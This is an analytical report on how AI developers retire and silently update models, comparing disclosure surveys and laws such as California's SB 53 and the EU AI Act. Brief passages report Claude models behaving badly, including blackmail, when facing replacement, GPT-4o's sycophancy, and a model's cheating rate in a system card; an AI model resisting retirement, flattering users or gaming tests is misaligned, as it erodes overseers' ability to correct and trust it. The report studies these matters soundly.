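A replacement that a developer recommends may itself soon be retired. In June, OpenAI recommended gpt-image-2 to customers whose older image models would shut down on 1 December. It is now retiring gpt-image-2 as well, so customers who switched to it have to move again by 10 February 2027. Similarly, OpenAI recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest when it retired the alias chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, then shut down the replacement in July.

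The public list does not preserve OpenAI's original recommendations. In August, the entry for the 22 April notice listed GPT-5.6 models as recommendations, but OpenAI did not release those models until the summer. OpenAI must have replaced the recommendations it gave customers in April.

The notices contain no evidence that the replacement will behave like the old model on a customer's tasks. OpenAI tells customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. This is sensible because OpenAI cannot test every customer's product, but it means customers have to do the testing themselves.

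A new model can have a better average score than the old one and still fail on requests the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old model handles 940 of a company's 1,000 test requests correctly and the new one handles 950. The new model might have fixed 50 failures and broken 40 requests that used to work. The company has to find those 40 before its customers do, and a benchmark score in a launch announcement will not identify them.

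Without published comparisons of old and new models, customers argue from their own experience. In the forum post *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a developer claimed that the newer models refused more requests and used a narrower vocabulary in creative work. Another forum user replied that the post contained factual errors. OpenAI could have provided relevant evidence by publishing refusal rates for the old and new models on the same prompts.

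On 30 November 2026, OpenAI will also close its Evals platform, which customers could use for such tests. It will remove GPT-5 and o3 from the API 11 days later. OpenAI directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo, but some will have to move their tests while also replacing their model.

### One model, several end dates

Claude 3 Haiku stayed on Amazon Bedrock for months after it left Anthropic's API. According to Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*, Google deprecated the model four days after Anthropic did and scheduled its shutdown for 23 August. Google gave six months' notice and Anthropic gave 60 days, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between their shutdown dates.

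| Model | Scheduled end dates in different places |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic API, 20 April 2026; Google Cloud, 23 August; Amazon Bedrock, 10 September |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic API, 19 February 2026; Snowflake, 28 April |
| GPT-4.1 | ChatGPT, 13 February 2026; GitHub Copilot, 1 June; OpenAI API, 14 January 2027 |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT, 13 February 2026; Snowflake, 16 April; OpenAI API, 23 October |

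A reseller can also end access before the developer does. GitHub gave users of its programming assistant Copilot 25 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4.1, which remained in OpenAI's API for another seven months. GitHub recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement, while OpenAI later recommended the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Customers therefore need the notice from the company that serves them the model.

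### Shorter notice in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users have usually had less warning than API customers. The table lists retirements for which OpenAI gave a future end date in its Model Release Notes in 2026.

| Announced | Model | Removed from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini | 13 February | 15 days |
| 18 March | GPT-5 Thinking mini, as an option users could select | Mid-April | 30 days |
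| 28 May | GPT-4.5 | 27 June | 30 days |
| 28 May | o3 | 26 August | 90 days |

In the May entry, OpenAI described both o3 and GPT-4.5 as models with limited usage but did not explain why o3 users got three times as much notice. In the notes, OpenAI first mentioned the retirement of GPT-5.1 on 11 March, the day it happened, although the company had said when it launched GPT-5.2 that paying users could keep GPT-5.1 for three months.

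### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users of GPT-4o, the model that people were most attached to, got the shortest notice in the table. OpenAI had already removed the model once, in August 2025, and restored it for paying users within days.

In its 29 January notice that it would retire GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) said some GPT-4o users had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since worked on the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

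Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could select it, because OpenAI offered it only to paying customers. If one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Most days' counts would also leave out people who used GPT-4o only once a week.

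Business and education customers had longer than other users. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could keep GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. Other users' old conversations stayed in ChatGPT, but a newer model would continue them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of what happens when companies alter or withdraw AI companions, calls this a "model-level change" because the companion seems to remain while the model behind it is different.

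OpenAI also said on 29 January that there were "no changes at this time" in the API. This was true of the dated GPT-4o snapshots, but OpenAI had announced in November that chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version used in ChatGPT, was due to shut down on 17 February. A user who moved to the API to keep that version would have had it for four days longer than in ChatGPT. After that, the newest GPT-4o version available dated from November 2024.

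### Who protested, and why

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the first wave of protest, in August 2025. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from just 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Lai argues that losing the choice of model was "a key catalyst" for the protest, but the study could show only that complaints about choice and demands for rights tended to appear together.

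The February retirement drew more posts than any other event covered by Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and had a language model classify them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. (A post could have two reasons.)

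Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. Wu infers that users doubted any replacement was viable. But people who had found one had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so the posts cannot show how many users adapted.

It is also unclear how much GPT-4o's successors differed from it. Protesters called them cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims across several generations of GPT models and did not find that empathy had changed. Fortune reported that OpenAI had added safeguards to detect health concerns and discourage the kind of relationships users had formed with GPT-4o. A model could sound as caring as GPT-4o in a test and still seem colder to a user if it no longer responded to their affection in kind.

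Some critics thought users' attachment to GPT-4o was a reason to retire it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one critic's view that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) concludes from the first protest that regulators and developers have more freedom to restrict a model's behaviour before many people become attached to it.

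That argument supports acting early, but it does not justify giving users already attached to a model only two weeks to prepare. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support service may be both an expected response and a consumer protection issue. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, found that the available evidence did not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

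### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 12 August 2025, Sam Altman posted about GPT-4o that "if we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice" (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, promised users advance notice "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans", according to *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*.

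OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, less than it had given API customers for earlier models. In April 2025 it gave them three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview and o1-preview, and six months for o1-mini. Its current policy allows notice as short as two weeks only for preview models, which it advises businesses not to rely on unless they can move quickly. Organisations on business plans could also keep GPT-4o for longer in custom GPTs. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to give "plenty of notice", and the campaigners had a good case on this point.

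OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in its notice, though GPT-4o's history of sycophancy and the lawsuits over it might have justified moving faster. It also left other versions of GPT-4o in the API for another 11 months. 9to5Mac's *PSA* points out that users could by then choose among several personalities, as Altman had promised.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve old models

In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer asked OpenAI whether it would store or delete GPT-4o's weights, a narrower question than whether it would keep the model available.

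In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of models it used extensively inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

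Anthropic gave four reasons for making retirement less final. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models might also have interests that matter morally, though Anthropic considers this uncertain. The fourth reason was safety. In tests, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement, as in the blackmail scenario mentioned earlier, and Anthropic hoped the change would make models less likely to resist being retired.

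Anthropic first tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement, but included requests that Anthropic standardise the process and give more support to users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published guidance for those users.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. The following month, it said it would keep the model available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API. Opus 3 had expressed a wish in interviews to continue sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

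These interviews are weak evidence of a model's preferences, if it has any, because training shapes how the model talks about itself. Preserving the weights has a clearer practical value. It costs little compared with serving a model to the public, and it lets Anthropic reverse a retirement if it later finds a reason to. Outsiders can check that Opus 3 is still accessible, but not that the weights are in storage.

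### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Researchers lose more than convenience when a model disappears. Suppose a 2025 study found that a model gave sound medical advice 62% of the time, and a team repeating it in 2027 gets 71% from the recommended replacement. The first study might have contained a mistake, or the new model might be better. Without the old model, the team cannot tell which. (The figures are invented.)

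The problem already affects research on model retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the #keep4o posts, and OpenAI plans to shut down its only listed snapshot of that model on 14 January 2027. After that, other researchers can check the classifications by hand or with a different model, but they cannot repeat Wu's procedure through OpenAI's standard API.

OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o to a dated model, but Wu found that it had never released a dated snapshot of the last version. Outside researchers can therefore no longer test the GPT-4o that users fought to keep, or measure how sycophantic it remained after the rollback of April 2025.

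Researchers who adapt a model with their own data lose their version too, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with the base model. In some cases, OpenAI offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this requires a deal with its sales team, and most academic groups probably couldn't afford one.

Researchers can save every prompt and answer so that others can check the analysis, but this does not let others ask the model new questions. Researchers can also use models whose weights anyone can download. Those experiments can be repeated later, but they cannot establish how ChatGPT answered its users. A company that preserved a retired model's weights could reopen it for research, provided it also kept the system prompt and other software that shaped the answers.

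## How fully companies disclose changes, as measured by outside surveys

Two groups of researchers have scored many companies' disclosures against fixed lists of questions. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, covers changes after launch. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities began in 2023, covers topics from training data to whistleblower policies, and only a few of its 100 questions concern changes.

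### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked 29 questions about each, on subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. Most questions are worth one point, but a few are worth more, such as the one on how much notice a company gives before retiring a model, which is worth up to three. The maximum score is 37, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, which have no comparable chatbot.

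The survey also included four questions about each of seven hosting services, which sell access to models they run on their own computers: Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

One person scored all the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access, and saved the evidence for each score. When every company got zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed.

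The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, though Cohere earned a slightly higher percentage, with 22 of a possible 35. Meta had the fewest, with 8. Its low score may partly reflect limited access, because its API was open only to some developers for part of the study.

The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals, which combine very different things. Only three of the 37 points depend on whether a company names the snapshot it evaluated, lets outsiders match the model in use to that evaluation, and ties its content policy to a model version. A company that did none of these could still score 34, or 92%.

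| Practice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Puts a version number or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents how to lock in a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
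| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Includes chatbot updates in its developer changelog | 1 of 7 |
| Names the snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

Abraham and Bucknall give the figure for behaviour changes as "four of nine" in their text but "C2=3/9" in the code beside it, so the correct number is uncertain. Readers can check it in the paper's accompanying spreadsheet, which lists each company's score. With either number, most of the companies that keep a changelog use it mainly to announce launches and prices.

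Only Mistral got the point for chatbot updates. This seems harsh on OpenAI, because its API changelog records some ChatGPT updates, such as the one in March 2026, though it doesn't describe them.

### From a GPT-5 safety score to the model in service

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to show why no company lets outsiders match an API response to an evaluation. In their example, an auditor picks a safety score from the GPT-5 system card and wants to know whether it describes the model OpenAI now serves through its API.

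1. The auditor finds the score in the card, where OpenAI reports a "not_unsafe" result for several categories of forbidden content. The results belong to models called gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, names that do not identify a fixed snapshot.
2. The API returns a dated name, gpt-5-2025-08-07, which OpenAI did not connect to the results in the card, so the link breaks here. The date is GPT-5's launch day, which makes this snapshot a reasonable guess, but OpenAI could have changed the model between the tests and the release.
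3. If OpenAI confirms the guess, the auditor has only its word that the system now in use is the one it tested.
4. The auditor looks up the rules the model was supposed to follow. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service, so the auditor cannot tell which revision applied to the model in the card. If the model now refuses more requests, OpenAI may have changed the rules, the model or both.
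5. The auditor could repeat the safety tests and compare the scores, but OpenAI's terms restrict the benchmarking of competing systems, which may put some testers off.

Someone using ChatGPT can't get past the first step, because OpenAI does not disclose which snapshot is behind the chatbot.

Anthropic came closest to providing the link. It stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which developers can request by name. But some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the released model may not get the same scores.

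Despite these gaps, six of the nine companies publish safety comparisons between successive versions, and six document substantial new testing for major releases. Companies could make the results much easier to use by printing the snapshot's name beside each score.

### What a content hash can and cannot prove

Replicate gives each version of a model an identifier based on a content hash, a kind of code used to detect edits. Old versions stay available, so a researcher can publish the identifier with a test result and others can later request the same version.

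Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the two versions are bit-for-bit identical. That depends on Replicate running the files it hashed, which a customer who sees only the answers cannot confirm. Still, Replicate has committed to an exact set of files, so a mistake or an undisclosed substitution would be harder to explain away.

A hash covers only the files that went into it. If a company hashed only the weights, it could rewrite the system prompt or adjust a safety classifier without changing the hash. All three faults that Anthropic explained in September 2025 would have left a hash of Claude's weights unchanged.

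A company could solve part of this problem by hashing the weights, system prompt and classifiers together. If a router chooses which model answers, each response would also have to carry the hash of the model that produced it. Even then, readers would learn only that something had changed, because correcting a typo in the system prompt and retraining the model would both produce a new hash.

The scores for hosting services don't show how unusual Replicate is. Six of the seven hosts, including Replicate, Amazon and Together AI, scored three out of four. Only Together AI got the point for disclosing how it quantizes models, so the other five must have earned the remaining three points, including one for "immutable deployment identifiers or content-hashed deployments". Amazon therefore got the same credit as Replicate on that criterion, although Abraham and Bucknall found no other service with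 an equivalent to Replicate's hashes.

Quantization and content filters are other reasons to record more than a model's name. Together AI discloses that it runs gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released publicly, in the quantized format MXFP4. Groq runs the same model but does not disclose the precision it uses. Microsoft adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, so a customer may get a refusal from Azure for a prompt that OpenAI's own service would answer.

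### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Two people scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and then settled their differences. People who gave the same proportion of points at random would agree about half the time, so the scoring was fairly consistent. Companies could then respond with corrections or new information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. The companies that took part scored about twice as high, partly because they could disclose information that outsiders could not have found.

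The average had been 58 in 2024, and Stanford announced the new results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Part of the drop reflects companies disclosing less. OpenAI, for instance, had named its computing provider in 2024 but no longer did. But the researchers also replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept nine unchanged and made some of the others stricter, so part of the drop comes from harder indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents this December edition as the current one.

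Three of the indicators directly concern changes to a model: whether the company publishes a changelog, whether it has a protocol for versions and retirement, and whether it discloses quantization.

All 13 companies got the point for a changelog, but the standard was low. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* requires a company to publish a version-by-version record of "new features, fixes, or performance improvements". The evidence for Anthropic consists mostly of announcements of new models and features. The researchers' example of a good entry names the version, says that mathematical reasoning improved, and gives a benchmark score before and after. Most real entries are not as good as this example, and a company can get the point without publishing anything like it.

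Six companies had no versioning protocol: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Amazon earned the point for this in 2024 by promising to tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. By 2025 its flagship was a Nova model, and Amazon told the researchers it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for the Nova family.

A yes-or-no indicator also doesn't capture changes in how much notice a protocol gives. Stanford CRFM's evidence for Anthropic includes a promise, marked with a footnote, of at least six months' notice before a model is retired. Anthropic's policy in 2026 promised 60 days. Anthropic would presumably get the point for either promise, whereas Abraham and Bucknall score the number of days.

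### Comparing the two surveys

Eight companies appear in both surveys.

| Company | Silent Updates Scorecard, share of maximum | Transparency Index, out of 100 | Versioning protocol in the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62.2% | 35 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 54.1% | 46 | Yes |
| Google | 48.6% | 41 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 40.5% | 32 | No |
| Mistral | 40.5% | 18 | No |
| xAI | 40.5% | 14 | No |
| AI21 | 34.3% | 66 | Yes |
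| Meta | 21.6% | 31 | No |

General openness is a poor guide to how well a company discloses changes. AI21 came third in the Transparency Index but eighth of nine in the Scorecard. OpenAI scored below the Index's average but earned the most Scorecard points. The single indicator on versioning matches the Scorecard results more closely, since the three highest-scoring companies in the table all have a protocol. The surveys were about a year apart, so some differences may reflect changes in company practice.

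The surveys' findings agree where they overlap. Nearly every company keeps a changelog, but far fewer explain how to follow a model from one version to the next, and outsiders have trouble checking safety results. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM had published the code and prompts needed to repeat a risk evaluation. For most of the other companies, an auditor who knew exactly which snapshot the company had tested still couldn't repeat the test.

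Neither survey measures whether a disclosure is true. Anthropic's original Claude 4 system card contained numerical safety results, which the Scorecard rewards, but it reported a cheating rate of 5% that should have been 19%. Both surveys also give credit for a changelog regardless of whether it tells readers what they need, so even OpenAI's three-sentence release note of 25 April 2025 would count towards that credit.

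The surveys also can't count the changes that companies never disclosed. A company that makes one silent update a year could have the same score as one that makes a hundred. Abraham and Bucknall suggest measuring the proportion of deployed versions that have no changelog entry in future research. Researchers would have to monitor the APIs continuously to do that, and they could still miss a short-lived version like the o4-mini snapshot that OpenAI withdrew in June 2025.

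### Contracts that restrict outside testing

If companies don't disclose enough, outsiders can test the models themselves, but contracts may limit this. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions at six of the nine companies. Of these six, only Cohere explicitly mentions benchmarking in its terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, which could cover benchmarking. The terms of Together AI, the hosting service that is most open about quantization, also prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

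Counting all six companies together probably overstates the obstacle for academics. Researchers still publish tests of these companies' models, including the studies of sycophancy in GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra. Abraham and Bucknall's example of a company enforcing such a clause involves two rivals. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Still, a researcher who depends on API access might hesitate to publish an unflattering result if the terms are unclear.

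Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for auditing, governance or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. It would be safer to require notice only after the tester has collected the model's answers, because a company that knows about a test in advance could treat the tester's account differently from an ordinary customer's.

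### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a company should have to disclose a change. Existing frameworks use terms such as "material change" without saying how large a change has to be. They would replace these with three triggers:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's benchmark results shift by more than a set amount, when its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or when it gains a dangerous capability it did not have before. The company must then repeat the full safety evaluation.
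- A drift trigger applies when a model's answers to a large set of prompts differ from earlier answers by more than a set amount. The company could compare the answers' meaning statistically, or count how often the model follows a required format. It must then update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the company changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the router, a tool or the computing allowed for each answer. It must then record the change in a log within a fixed period.

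The proposal describes its thresholds as illustrative but gives no numbers, so it is still an outline. Applying it to past cases shows roughly what it would catch.

| Case | Likely trigger | What the company would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Drift | Update its documentation |
| Grok's old instructions return, July 2025 | Component | Log the change |
| Anthropic's routing fault, August 2025 | None at first | Nothing |
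| Shorter thinking time in ChatGPT, January 2026 | Component | Log the change |

The triggers would have helped most with the reduction in ChatGPT's thinking time, which OpenAI would have had to log within a fixed period. They would have helped less with sycophancy, because flattery is not a refusal or, in the usual sense, a dangerous capability. OpenAI would probably have had to repeat its safety evaluation only if the benchmarks or safety prompts had covered sycophancy.

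Anthropic could not have logged its routing fault because it did not know about the fault, which at first probably affected too few requests for a drift test to detect.

### Would the triggers work?

Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the cost. Running the prompts for a drift test is cheap. In an invented example, a company sends 10,000 prompts to both the old and new versions, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. At $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $200. A full safety evaluation is far more expensive because it may involve expert testers and trials with human volunteers. The rule would therefore need a capability threshold that small updates rarely cross, and the company would have to run the benchmarks after every update to check whether the update had crossed it.

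Companies might also game a fixed set of prompts by keeping a model's answers to them stable while its other behaviour changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly, or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem. New prompts also make it harder to measure change, because nobody has the old model's answers to them. Testers would therefore need access to the old version too, which is another reason for companies to keep old snapshots available.

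A company could also avoid the triggers by splitting a large change into small updates, unless it had to compare each version with the last one it fully documented. Anthropic's rules on retesting had the same problem.

A badly chosen threshold would produce a flood of trivial notices. Suppose a company checks 50 kinds of behaviour after each update, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

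1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Nearly every update would then require a notice, even if nothing had changed. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per check lowers that share to about 5%, but the checks would miss more real changes unless the company also used more prompts. With enough prompts, even tiny differences become statistically detectable, so the rule should also specify the smallest difference that matters.

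Component triggers could produce even more notices because they apply to changes of any size, even a corrected comma in a system prompt. That would be tolerable if each notice were an entry in a searchable log, but much less so if each were an email to every customer. A machine-readable changelog would let customers filter out what they don't need, but only two of the nine companies in the Scorecard offer one.

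Companies have already cited trade secrets to justify not disclosing information. In its report to Wan and colleagues, Google argued that competitors could work out its methods by combining details about a model's computing, size and design. This argument is plausible for those details but much weaker for the date of an update. Anthropic also called its quantization proprietary, though Together AI publishes the equivalent information for models it hosts.

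Companies could serve the proposal's purpose without publishing every component in full. OpenAI could log that it had adjusted ChatGPT's router on a certain day, and that the share of messages going to a reasoning model had fallen from 12% to 8% (again, invented figures), without revealing how the router decides. A hash of a model's weights would reveal even less, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

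## Legal duties to disclose model changes

Developers of the largest models already have some legal duties when they change a model, whereas Abraham and Bucknall's triggers are only a proposal. California and the European Union have rules in force, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote these rules mainly to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and developers submit much of the required paperwork to regulators in confidence.

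### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so updates can bring a model under the law. If a developer used 0.90 × 10²⁶ operations for the original model and 0.04 × 10²⁶ for each update, the third update would take the total over the threshold.

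A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report includes details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

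The Act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore sets its own threshold, but must by law follow it. It can change the threshold as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but they don't need a framework, so nothing in the Act indicates what counts as a substantial modification for them. They also face no fine for failing to publish, because the Act's civil penalty applies only to large developers. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

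It is unclear whether a change outside the weights, such as a new system prompt or router, produces a modified "model". It might, because the Act defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system" that turns inputs into outputs. The Act also treats giving outsiders a model to use as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company running an A/B test on thousands of users could therefore argue that it need not publish anything until the test is over.

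SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. It has no rule on how to correct a published report. An honest mistake in a system card, such as the incorrect cheating rates reported for Claude 4, would probably not break the law even if the developer never fixed it.

An older California law, summarised at the start of SB 53, may apply to more updates. It requires developers to post documentation about their training data before releasing a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" to one. Readers could learn from this that a company had trained on a new kind of data, but not how the model's behaviour had changed.

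### New York's RAISE Act

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act uses the same computing threshold as California's and requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that, as in California, large developers must say in their frameworks when a modification is big enough to require disclosure.

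New York could define "substantially modified" more easily than California, because the Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office could, for example, require a new report whenever a model's refusals changed by more than a set amount.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025, she announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

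### What the AI Act requires in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's life. Under this reading, a post-training update does not create a new model, even years after release, but the provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout the model's life. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

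The European Commission is more lenient with companies that fine-tune someone else's model. According to its *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model, and then they have to document only their own changes.

Providers of models with systemic risk can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or by other adequate means. OpenAI has signed the Code. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories write a Model Report that explains to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, why a model's risks are acceptable.

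The public sees only a few of the documents that the Act and the Code require.

| Document | Who receives it | When the provider must revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Throughout the model's life |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Those companies | Throughout the model's life |
| Summary of training content | The public | In circumstances set by a Commission template |
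| Model Report | AI Office | When its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and in some cases every six months |
| Summary of the Model Report | The public, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | When the provider updates the report, under the same condition |
| Serious incident report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |

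The Model Report contains information that would let outsiders answer several questions they otherwise cannot. It describes the versions of the model on the market and how their risks differ, and it includes the system prompt. The AI Office receives the report with no redactions except those required by national security laws.

### When a Model Report needs an update

The rules on updates are in Measure 7.6 of the Code, which is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A provider must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Examples of such grounds include:

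- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances (such as its access to tools);
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other products;
- a serious incident or near miss;
- evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate.

The Code lists further post-training, new tools and more computing for each answer as possible causes of the first kind of change. It can therefore apply to changes that don't alter the weights, such as letting a model think for longer. OpenAI's reduction of ChatGPT's thinking time would be unlikely to trigger an update, because a model that thinks less is normally less dangerous.

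If a deliberate change to a model requires the provider to update its report, the provider must finish both the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the assessment is required before "a significant update" of an existing model. That is a fair summary if "significant" means significant for systemic risk. A provider could completely change a chatbot's personality without having to update the report, as long as its reasons for accepting the risks still held.

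The provider must send the AI Office an updated report within five business days of internal approval. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can take up to 15 more business days, but it must send an interim report without delay. Each update includes a version number, a date and a changelog of what the provider revised and why.

Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To meet that last condition, a model must not score materially higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and the provider must know of no difference likely to increase the risk materially.

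### OpenAI's procedure

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It is both the framework that SB 53 requires and a public summary of the one that the Code requires. OpenAI treats California's transparency report and Europe's Model Report as the same document, and also publishes details in system cards.

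OpenAI follows the Code's main test and will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for instance because post-training has materially changed what the model can do.

The six-month rule in OpenAI's framework is weaker than the Code's. The Code requires an updated report unless an exception applies, while OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" it. OpenAI also considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. Unlike the Code's exception, this one leaves out propensities and affordances, and it adds the word "materially". Under OpenAI's wording, the report could go without an update even if the model had become much more manipulative, as long as it was no more capable. The Code's text would still apply to OpenAI as a signatory, but the framework shows outsiders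 what the company plans to do.

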